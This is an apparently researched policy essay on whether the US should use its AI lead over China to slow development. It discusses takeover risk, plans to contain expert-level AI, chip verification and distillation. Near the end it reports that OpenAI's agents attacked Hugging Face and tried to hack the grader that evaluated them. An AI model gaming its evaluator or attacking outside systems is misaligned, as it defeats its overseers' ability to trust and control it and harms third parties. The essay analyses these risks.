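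Jackson intends his argument for futures between abundance and catastrophe, so it does not address the view that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate all the others. It is a better reply to people who see markets and economic growth as the prize. Most of his proposals are about how a country uses AI and recovers from accidents, so even someone determined never to slow down could accept them.

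A more basic reply is that if an AI system escaped human control and took over, it would make little difference which country had built it. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Opponents of a slowdown can argue that China would build the same system a few months later anyway. Amodei, who partly agrees, still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This is a good reason for the United States not to stop indefinitely on its own, but it does not rule out a delay shorter than the lead, since the United States would still build the system first.

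### Two years or a few months

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". But he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety. So he accepts the objection only when the lead is short.

The choice can be written as a simple comparison. A slowdown is worthwhile if

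R × C > L × D

where R is how much it reduces the probability of losing control of AI, C is how bad that would be, L is how much it raises the probability that China takes a lasting lead, and D is how bad that would be.

Suppose losing control would be twice as bad as losing the lead to China, and a six-month slowdown would cut the risk of losing control by 3 percentage points. That benefit would offset a 6-point increase in the risk of losing the lead. With a lead of a few months, the slowdown might raise that risk by 10 points, so the country should keep going. With a two-year lead, it might raise the risk by only 1 point, so the country should slow down. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about the dangers could disagree about a slowdown because they estimate the lead differently.

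Irreversible loss and a careless rival would both make D larger. These concerns apply to a lead of any length, but they matter much less when the leader could slow down and probably keep the lead. L also depends on how much the leader slows. According to The Times of Israel, Amodei thinks that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

The case against slowing down is strongest when the United States would be undertaking a long delay alone, late in a takeoff, with a lead of only a few months. It is much weaker against safety rules that cause little delay, or against a modest slowdown that begins early. A longer lead could persuade someone like Sacks, who opposes giving up any of the current lead because he estimates it at only six to nine months.

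The argument for using the lead to slow down would probably not persuade Trump. He already believes the lead is large, but he told an audience in September that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen". Someone who thinks there is no risk of that has no safety reason to slow down, however long the lead is.

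## The case that pursuing a lead makes the race more dangerous

A third group of writers fears losing control of AI as much as Aschenbrenner does, and for that reason wants the United States to stop trying to get far ahead. They think gaining a two-year lead would involve so many risks that a country would end up no safer. Some come from the country's own haste, and others from what a rival might do if it expected to lose.

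### Less time at every level

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first argue that racing hinders the leader's own safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. Suppose that racing to build it makes AI development twice as fast. Each generation of systems is then replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it as an assistant. They learn less at each level of ability, so they know less when AI reaches dangerous levels. A race also gives companies a reason to move people and compute out of safety work.

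The paper uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, which is the most capable AI it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built. Safety research extends the safety range, and ordinary AI research advances the frontier. When tests show that the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold back. A developer that refuses to hold back gets little from testing for dangerous abilities or auditing for hidden goals, because it might learn that its next system is unsafe and build it anyway.

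Aschenbrenner could reply that Carlsmith's model supports having a lead, because a lead lets a developer hold back. The argument about halved research time is harder for him to answer, because the country has to hurry to get ahead before it can slow down. Whether the early haste is worthwhile depends mostly on how the follower responds.

Suppose AI has to pass through ten levels of ability, each normally taking six months, and the follower is one level behind. The leader doubles its speed and completes the first eight levels in 24 months instead of 48. If the follower keeps its old pace, it completes the eighth level in month 54, which is 30 months after the leader. The leader has lost 24 months of study at the early levels, but it can spend an extra 24 months on the last two and still be ahead. By Amodei's reasoning, that is a good trade, because researchers learn more from systems close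 to the dangerous ones.

But if the follower doubles its speed too, it completes the eighth level three months after the leader instead of six. The leader has still lost the same 24 months of study.

China's real response would probably fall somewhere in between. China has too few chips to double its speed at will, but faster American progress would give Chinese companies better models to distill.

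A race would also leave countries less time to make the laws and agreements they need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislatures, courts and diplomats do not work faster just because AI does. Countries would need these laws and agreements even if AI systems were aligned, because alignment alone would not stop a criminal from misusing an obedient system or a frightened government from starting a war.

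### A rival that expects to lose

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what supporters of a race usually assume, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, even a nuclear power trailing in the race would see its rival's project as a threat to its survival.

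The follower could try to steal the leader's work. If it succeeded, it would keep pace, and the leader would have paid for the progress of both. If the leader's security were too good, the follower would have a reason to stop the project by force before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The follower does not understand the importance of superintelligence. In that case it is not racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
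- The leader keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- The follower thinks it has a good chance of winning. This requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to allow a six-month delay may also be long enough to frighten China. There is some middle ground between a large lead and none, since spying rarely succeeds or fails completely. China, for example, gets part of American progress through distillation, is still months behind, and has not gone to war over it. But today's lead may leave the US no time for a delay.

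The dilemma also depends on the assumption that a small lead in AI would bring military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a country could dominate a rival whose AI was only slightly weaker. Its AI might need to be at level 30 while the rival's was at level 15. If so, a lead of several months should worry China much less, but it would also be less valuable to the leading country.

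Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage already limits what any country can do. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to monopolize superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert interference or cyberattack if possible and by striking data centers as a last resort. Rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or fail, because success would leave them at the leader's mercy and a loss of control would endanger everyone. Data centers built deep underground would take three to five times as long to construct and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

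Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence in the United States. But they see a benefit in the threat of sabotage. If every country expects its project to be sabotaged if it goes too far, all may hold back, which would give the world time without anyone needing a lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this standoff would last. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a country advance without the huge data centers its rivals can threaten. If projects became very hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. The standoff also works only if every government believes in it.

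It is uncertain whether any government would attack to stop a rival's AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) covers the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. It gives several reasons to doubt that a country would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would become more likely if a rival could see an intelligence explosion under way.

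So the danger may be small now and greatest in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner wants the leader to pause. The pause could reassure a rival that could verify it. Without verification, the rival would see American data centers running at full power and could not tell whether they were doing alignment research or training a stronger model.

Fear of losing may also make the leader accept more risk from its own systems. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leading scientist on the Manhattan Project, said that a chance above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

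### Whether the race already exists

*Against Aschenbrenner* warned in 2024 that talk of an unavoidable race could help cause one. Rendall and colleagues return to this criticism with more evidence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. He found it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some of those people probably believe the claim, but technology companies also benefit when Washington sees regulation as helping China.

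In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum listed signs that no all-out race had begun. Governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers published the weights of many frontier models. If American leaders sprinted because they mistakenly believed a race was under way, they could start one by convincing China that restraint was hopeless.

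These signs do not prove that China has chosen restraint. A country that wanted to race but lacked the chips might look much the same, and public statements reveal little about secret plans. Much of the evidence also dates from before the summer of 2026, when AI began to noticeably speed up its own development. Since then, the Chinese government has rejected a slowdown.

Supporters of a lead reply that the race exists whatever the United States does. Companies in both countries would indeed compete for customers even if neither government ever mentioned a race. But American policy could still affect whether this commercial competition turns into a more dangerous contest in which both governments put everything they have into superintelligence.

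Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic to be certain that a rival will race no matter what, and they do not say what a country should do in that case. They do note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, which might be a reason not to race even then.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt the later stages of Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence, that China would then accept American terms, and that the American government would care about safety at that point. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

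An American victory might also endanger democracy in the United States. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. A coup could happen without a race too, but a hurried, secret project would leave less time to prevent it.

### Getting ahead without racing to superintelligence

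Katzke and Futerman distinguish an American lead in technology generally, which they do not object to, from an effort to reach superintelligence first. The United States could have better chips and more productive industries than China and still stop short of building an AI that would let it dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want the country to make more of its own chips and drones and use AI widely in its armed forces, while giving up any attempt at a monopoly.

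A superintelligence project was easier to distinguish from civilian AI in 2024 than it is now. Katzke and Futerman expected the two to look different, partly because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers. But companies now sell access to their best models and use AI to develop the next ones, so a Chinese observer would struggle to tell whether an American company was extending its commercial lead or heading for superintelligence. The company might not know either, because nobody can say exactly how capable a system must be to start an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

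How a country gets ahead may therefore be easier to judge than where it intends to stop. If it speeds up its own research, its safety researchers lose the full amount of time that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. If it restricts chip sales to its rival instead, they have as much time with each generation of models as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow competitors as part of racing, but their argument about halved research time does not apply to such attempts.

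Chip controls can provoke a rival. Chinese experts quoted in the *Global Times* saw American policy as containment, and a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to steal models. Better protection against theft is harder to call aggressive, although a rival that can no longer spy may become more nervous about what it can't see. A secret government programme would be the worst choice because it would combine haste with secrecy and concentrate the work in a few places, giving an enemy an obvious target.

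Most of the measures Kumari recommends, such as chip controls and secure model weights, therefore hold up fairly well against this criticism. But they are slow, and a government that grew impatient with them might turn to a sprint.

### When it pays to hold back

Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Their critics think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

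Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the difference by giving each outcome a value for one country:

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They intend only the order of the values to matter, but the numbers can show how much trust each view requires. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. On the critics' values, holding back is worth 5p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if

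5p > 1 + 2p, or p > 1/3.

A country would need to be only a little more than one-third confident in its rival. With Katzke and Futerman's values, one-ninth would be enough. If supporters of racing are right, no amount of confidence is enough, because racing is always worth more.

The result depends heavily on the value of 5 assigned to mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of both countries racing, because it is dangerous, and of one country racing alone, because victory might not bring domination. After those changes, mutual restraint is still worth 3, the same as racing alone, and holding back never does better than racing. They then raise mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks further. Someone who doubts that the two governments could cooperate would not accept that last step, and without it the case for restraint fails even on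 the critics' other assumptions.

Katzke and Futerman use another example to show what an agreement would have to achieve. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own country's survival would go ahead. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, it would hold back.

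### An agreement in place of a lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, describes such an agreement in detail. In it, the United States and China sign a deal in 2029, pause the development of more capable AI in 2035 and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready.

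Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that distrust each other could keep to the deal. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. They would use sales records to help track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, where each side could inspect the other's activity. The planners estimate this would account for 98.5 percent of all chips.

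Companies would keep training and selling AI up to a capability limit that both governments raised together. The limit would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level would then work on alignment inside guarded data centers before anyone built anything smarter. The planners do not assume that these systems would be trustworthy, and rely mainly on guards, monitoring and limited network connections to keep them from escaping.

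The plan delays superintelligence by ten years, far longer than any likely American lead would allow. In return, the United States would give up its lead in the capability of its models. The planners think China would sign partly because it is losing and would prefer a guaranteed tie to defeat. Their plan therefore supports one argument for seeking a lead, that being ahead can help persuade a rival to negotiate. Plan A would offer the tie while the outcome is still open, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait to make his offer until China knew it could not win.

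That might make China more willing to agree and the United States less willing, because a larger American lead means China gains more from a tie and the United States gives up more. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the United States makes only good decisions. But a president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" would be unlikely to offer a tie.

A deal might also not hold. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Tracking chips addresses the verification problem but not the military demand. Astral Codex Ten concedes that arms agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and Russia and the United States let their last major treaty on nuclear arms expire in 2026. The planners want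 to finish within a decade or two, before politics or better technology undermines the agreement.

The planners also have to allow for cheating. They calculate that if China hid the remaining 1.5 percent of chips and used them to develop dangerous AI, it would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The United States would have that time to discover the project, argue about the evidence and respond.

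An agreement therefore needs its own safety margin, which is the time between when cheating is discovered and when the cheater gains a decisive advantage. This margin could be much shorter than planners hope. If inspectors missed 10 percent of the chips instead of 1.5 percent, a secret project could have nearly seven times as much compute. If the cheater also stole an expert-level model from a licensed data center, it could skip years of work.

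A national lead would be useful before such an agreement began. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centers would take one or two years to get ready. A country with a year to spare could slow down while engineers built the equipment and diplomats settled the terms, but without a lead it would probably keep racing until the agreement took effect.

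## How long the American lead would last if the United States slowed

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. Almost all of these are calendar lags, meaning the time since American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. A president deciding whether to slow down would need the catch-up time, which depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own research and how much from American work.

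### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI has done the most thorough work on the lag, according to ChinaTalk. It finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Analysts can estimate the lag by checking when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, warns that progress is uneven because companies release models only every few weeks or months. China looks furthest behind just before one of its companies releases a strong model, and closest just after.

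The individual Chinese models that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has followed mostly fit the average. DeepSeek admitted that its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint US-UK government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

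Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so how far open-weight models trail closed ones is almost another measure of how far China trails the United States. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, put the lag at about 4.4 months. It compared the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take people. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. The strongest open models need far more hardware than most organisations own, but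 this is unlikely to stop the Chinese government from using them.

The American lead looks smallest in Stanford University's AI Index. In March 2026, the best American model scored only 39 points, or 2.7 percent, above the best Chinese one, down from a gap of more than 1,300 points in May 2023, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). If 39 points is 2.7 percent, scores are in the 1,400s, and a gap of 1,300 points would have left the best Chinese model of 2023 near zero. The 2023 figure may therefore mean only that the ranking had no serious Chinese entry.

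This 2.7 percent is a capability gap, and its size depends on the scale. On the commercial index run by Artificial Analysis, the scores of 65 and 47 from late November are 28 percent apart. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

### Why release dates may understate the lead

OpenAI and Anthropic often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. If an American company finishes a model in February and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in November, the lag is seven months by release date but nine by completion date. This is why ChinaTalk raises its estimate of the lag from seven months to nine, though the size of the adjustment is its own judgement. The months before release matter in an intelligence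 explosion because a company can use an unreleased model to develop the next one.

### Whether the lead is narrowing

Until the summer of 2026, open-weight models were closing the gap with closed models. The AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in roughly a year.

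More recently, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the lag could grow to nine months. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centers to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked chips. American companies had also made distillation harder.

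On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader at the start of September, while the best Chinese model was 18 points behind by late November. These figures exaggerate how much the gap widened, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. Epoch still found a lag of six to seven months when it compared two recent models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the evidence for a quickly vanishing lead therefore dates from before September.

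### What the chips buy and what copying takes back

A lead of seven months is surprisingly short given how many more chips American companies have. IFP estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with compute in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China:

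13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

The result is close to the lag that Epoch observes. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The experiment shows that distillation works well, but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

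They have probably gained a lot. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that work. A follower can skip much of that trial and error through distillation, which means training on the American models' answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months. It also quotes policy researcher Saif Khan's estimate that China's lag could almost double without distillation.

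ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months. It prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riders save effort by following close behind others. A company that trails by a few months can buy older training data cheaply and use methods that others have shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information. No defence against distillation would stop this kind of learning.

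Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives more credit to Chinese researchers. He told a congressional committee that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese companies have made real advances in getting more out of each chip. ChinaTalk replies that there is no obvious reason why companies with few chips would find such advances faster than companies with many, and that American companies can use Chinese discoveries too. The disagreement matters because an American slowdown would leave China less to copy but would not stop Chinese research.

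Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newest defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences hide a model's reasoning, but they can't hide the steps it takes when it edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer. Chinese companies have concentrated on this kind of work. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on coding agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is also where China is closest to the United States. Since AI research is mostly software work, the average lag may overstate the American lead in the ability most likely to start an intelligence explosion.

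### Sixteen, nine or three and a half times the compute

Published compute ratios differ because they measure different things, such as production and access. In its August report, IFP estimated that the United States had a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. The advantage in access is smaller because China also gets computing power through approved chip sales, smuggling, rented data centers, and foreign factories that may supply Chinese front companies. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

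Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 is also between the two countries, so it is close to IFP's tenfold figure, while his 3.5 to 1 is between single companies. IFP's later figure of 16 to 1 is for the leading companies of each country. It can be consistent with 3.5 to 1 if it refers to their combined compute and more American companies share the larger total, but the two estimates conflict if it is a ratio between typical individual companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also cites the division of chips among many companies to explain why about five times the compute would produce a lead of only three to six months.

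Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed, which is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87). If research speed grows with the square root of compute, four times the compute doubles it and sixteen times quadruples it. If a Chinese company caught up, an American rival with 3.5 times as much compute could match the Chinese company's research speed using about 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security.

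IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead at a ratio of 16 to 1, or four doublings, works out to a little over three months per doubling. If the same rate applied to smaller ratios, 9 to 1 would give a lead of about ten months and 3.5 to 1 about six.

The six-month estimate assumes no distillation, yet it is nearly the whole lag that Epoch observes. The choice of ratio therefore affects how much China appears to depend on American work. At 16 to 1, copying would have erased about half of the lead that China's rivals should have had. At 3.5 to 1, China could be roughly where its own chips would put it, and an American slowdown might do little to slow China.

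Under the three-months-per-doubling rule, a cap on research compute might also shorten the lead less than people expect. An American company that gave up half its research compute would eventually lose about three months of its lead. IFP thinks better defences against distillation could add about seven months to the lead, and tighter chip controls several more. At best, it thinks the lead could exceed two years, which is what Aschenbrenner wanted.

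### How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

If the United States stopped, China could keep learning from it for a while but would gradually run out of things to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around this idea. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the follower's monthly progress into two parts:

progress = own research + δ × capability gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower has more to copy when the gap is wide. As the gap closes, diffusion slows until the follower advances only through its own research.

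Suppose the follower is six units behind and has been keeping pace with the leader at one unit a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion then closes 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 13 percent, of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower is still gaining one unit a month. Once it has halved the gap, it gains only 0.6, and near the end it gains little more than 0.2. The total time it needs is

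(1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δ × gap ÷ own research) = 7.5 × ln 5 ≈ 12 months

Closing the first half of the gap takes less than four months, and closing the second half takes more than eight. A follower that made all its progress through its own research would close the whole gap in only six months.

Gan's full model also lets compute grow and lets better AI speed up research. The follower is again six months behind, draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calculated the diffusion share that would be consistent with them, rather than measuring it. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lag would require a share of 94 percent and an eight-month lag 58 percent. Gan calls the calibration illustrative. It shows how catching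 up could take a year but is not evidence that China would need that long.

The basic idea has some support from inside China. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to truly surpass the original. Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

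The 12-month figure also assumes that the follower has very few chips. The follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same level of ability, which corresponds to about 1.7 percent of the leader's compute under Gan's square-root rule. Gan also tries cases where the follower is still six months behind but does more of its own research. The compute ratios below apply the same rule to those cases.

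| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader stops now | Catch-up time after both pause for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 (main case) | 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 14 to 1 | 61% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 to 1 | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 2 to 1 | 0% | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 to 1 | 0% | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

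IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 is close to the 14 to 1 case, and Parrack's 3.5 to 1 lies between the 6 to 1 and 2 to 1 cases. At those ratios, China would catch up with a halted United States in roughly seven to nine months rather than twelve. This is a crude way to combine separate estimates, but it suggests that the main case overstates how long the American lead would last.

With equal compute and no diffusion, the follower needs 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because it has more chips now than the leader had then. Compute also keeps growing during a pause. In Gan's model it doubles every six months, so after two years each side has 16 times as many chips as when it stopped. If the follower then resumed work in secret, it would catch up in 5.7 months in the main case, even though the capability gap had not changed during the pause.

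This limits how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. As they have less time to discover cheating and respond, they need more monitoring, until it costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the limit would fall to 10.9 months.

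Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of these limits, but they depend on how much each government values survival and control over the other. Gan chose those values for the example and says no evidence guided the choice.

In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months in the main case, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it by 1.5 months. Small cuts of the same percentage to either one add about the same amount of time. If a country could keep its methods secret, it could therefore gain about as much from doing so as from restricting its rival's chips.

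### Slowing down without stopping

Few people propose that the United States stop completely. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead as long as it does at least as much research as its rival does on its own. If the rival caught up, it would have nothing left to copy, and the side with more research compute would pull ahead.

In Gan's main case, the leader could stay ahead while using less than 1 percent of its compute for research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The minimum is higher under the published compute ratios. If a Chinese company also used half its compute for research, its American rival would have to match that amount, or about 3 percent of the American company's compute at a ratio of 16 to 1 and 14 percent at 3.5 to 1. Larsen and Dean's proposed limit of 15 percent is just above the higher figure. A leader that used only the minimum would eventually be barely ahead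 and would have no time to react to a surprise.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about limits on research inputs, such as caps on compute or on the use of AI to automate research. It expects that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and too few chips to take full advantage of the slowdown.

Parrack thinks slowing down could lose even less time, because racing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by October 2026. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might not slow the company down at all. That is possible, but if the company progressed just as fast, it would have little extra time for alignment research before reaching the next level of ability.

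The timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its size. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between two countries has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Capping the leader's monthly risk raises that chance to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing, and requiring the leader to do its research with older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, which lets the follower catch up and build equally dangerous systems.

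By contrast, limiting research to 5 percent of compute throughout takeoff and spending 25 percent on safety lowers the risk to 41 percent. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to develop its successors resembles the rule about older models, so it might have the same drawback. All these percentages depend on Gan's assumptions about danger, including that the first country to finish takeoff ends the threat from the other.

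In ChinaTalk's other case, companies would keep developing AI at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If following American models is worth six months of progress to China, a six-month delay would deprive Chinese companies of about six months of new models to copy. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or widen.

The public might think the American lead was shrinking when it was not. If American companies began holding every model for an extra six months before release, a seven-month lead in release dates would at first shrink to one month, although the companies would be just as far ahead internally. Politicians who judged the race by public rankings could conclude that the delay had wasted the lead and demand that it end.

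Delaying release would do more to prevent misuse by customers than to prevent loss of control, which can happen before a model is released. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face before the models they ran on had reached the public. Limits on research would address loss of control more directly, but would reduce the lead more.

Either approach also depends on how much China is still copying. If American companies shut out distillers before slowing down, they would start with a longer lead, but the slowdown would then hold China back less, because China would already have lost much of what it used to copy.

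### The remaining margin and the risk of theft

The earlier example of a spendable margin subtracted seven months in all, so a catch-up time of seven to nine months would leave at most two months. If the calendar lag narrowed to four months and catching up still took twice as long as the lag, catching up would take eight months, leaving a margin of one month.

The two months deducted for error in that example are probably too few. Estimates of the calendar lag alone range from three to nine months, and in Gan's cases the same six-month lag leads to catch-up times from 4.4 to 12 months. A government therefore could not know whether it had any time to slow down.

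Theft of model weights could eliminate even a large lead. IFP says that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. It expects foreign governments to try especially hard to steal any model that can fully automate AI research.

Chinese developers could still copy American models' abilities even if the weights were guarded. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2026) point out that distillation bypasses such protection entirely, and that once one Chinese developer has extracted an ability, others can distill it from that developer's models.

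A pause would make stolen weights more valuable. During a race, a stolen model soon falls behind the leader's newer ones, but during a pause it remains as good as anything the leader has. The United States would probably have to end the pause if it noticed the theft, and if it didn't notice, it might keep pausing while China pulled ahead.

Parrack therefore lists time to improve security as a benefit of pacing. IFP cites estimates by the research organisation RAND that a secure data center for running such models would cost 37 to 50 million dollars as a proof of concept and 277 to 345 million at a larger scale. Those are small sums for the leading AI companies, but building the facilities and moving models into them takes time. If the United States began that work only after stopping, its most valuable models would be exposed while China was catching up.

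## What extra months could buy in alignment and verification

If the United States has only a couple of months to spare, whether it should use them depends on how much safer they would make its AI. A pause helps only if the leader learns something that makes its later systems less dangerous, because existing systems keep running and the follower keeps gaining in the meantime.

### What a leader would do with the time

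Alignment researchers would probably start with things that have already gone wrong. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents in the attack on Hugging Face sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. Researchers could try to reproduce this behaviour, find out which part of the training encouraged it, change that part, and see whether the behaviour returned in situations the new training had not covered.

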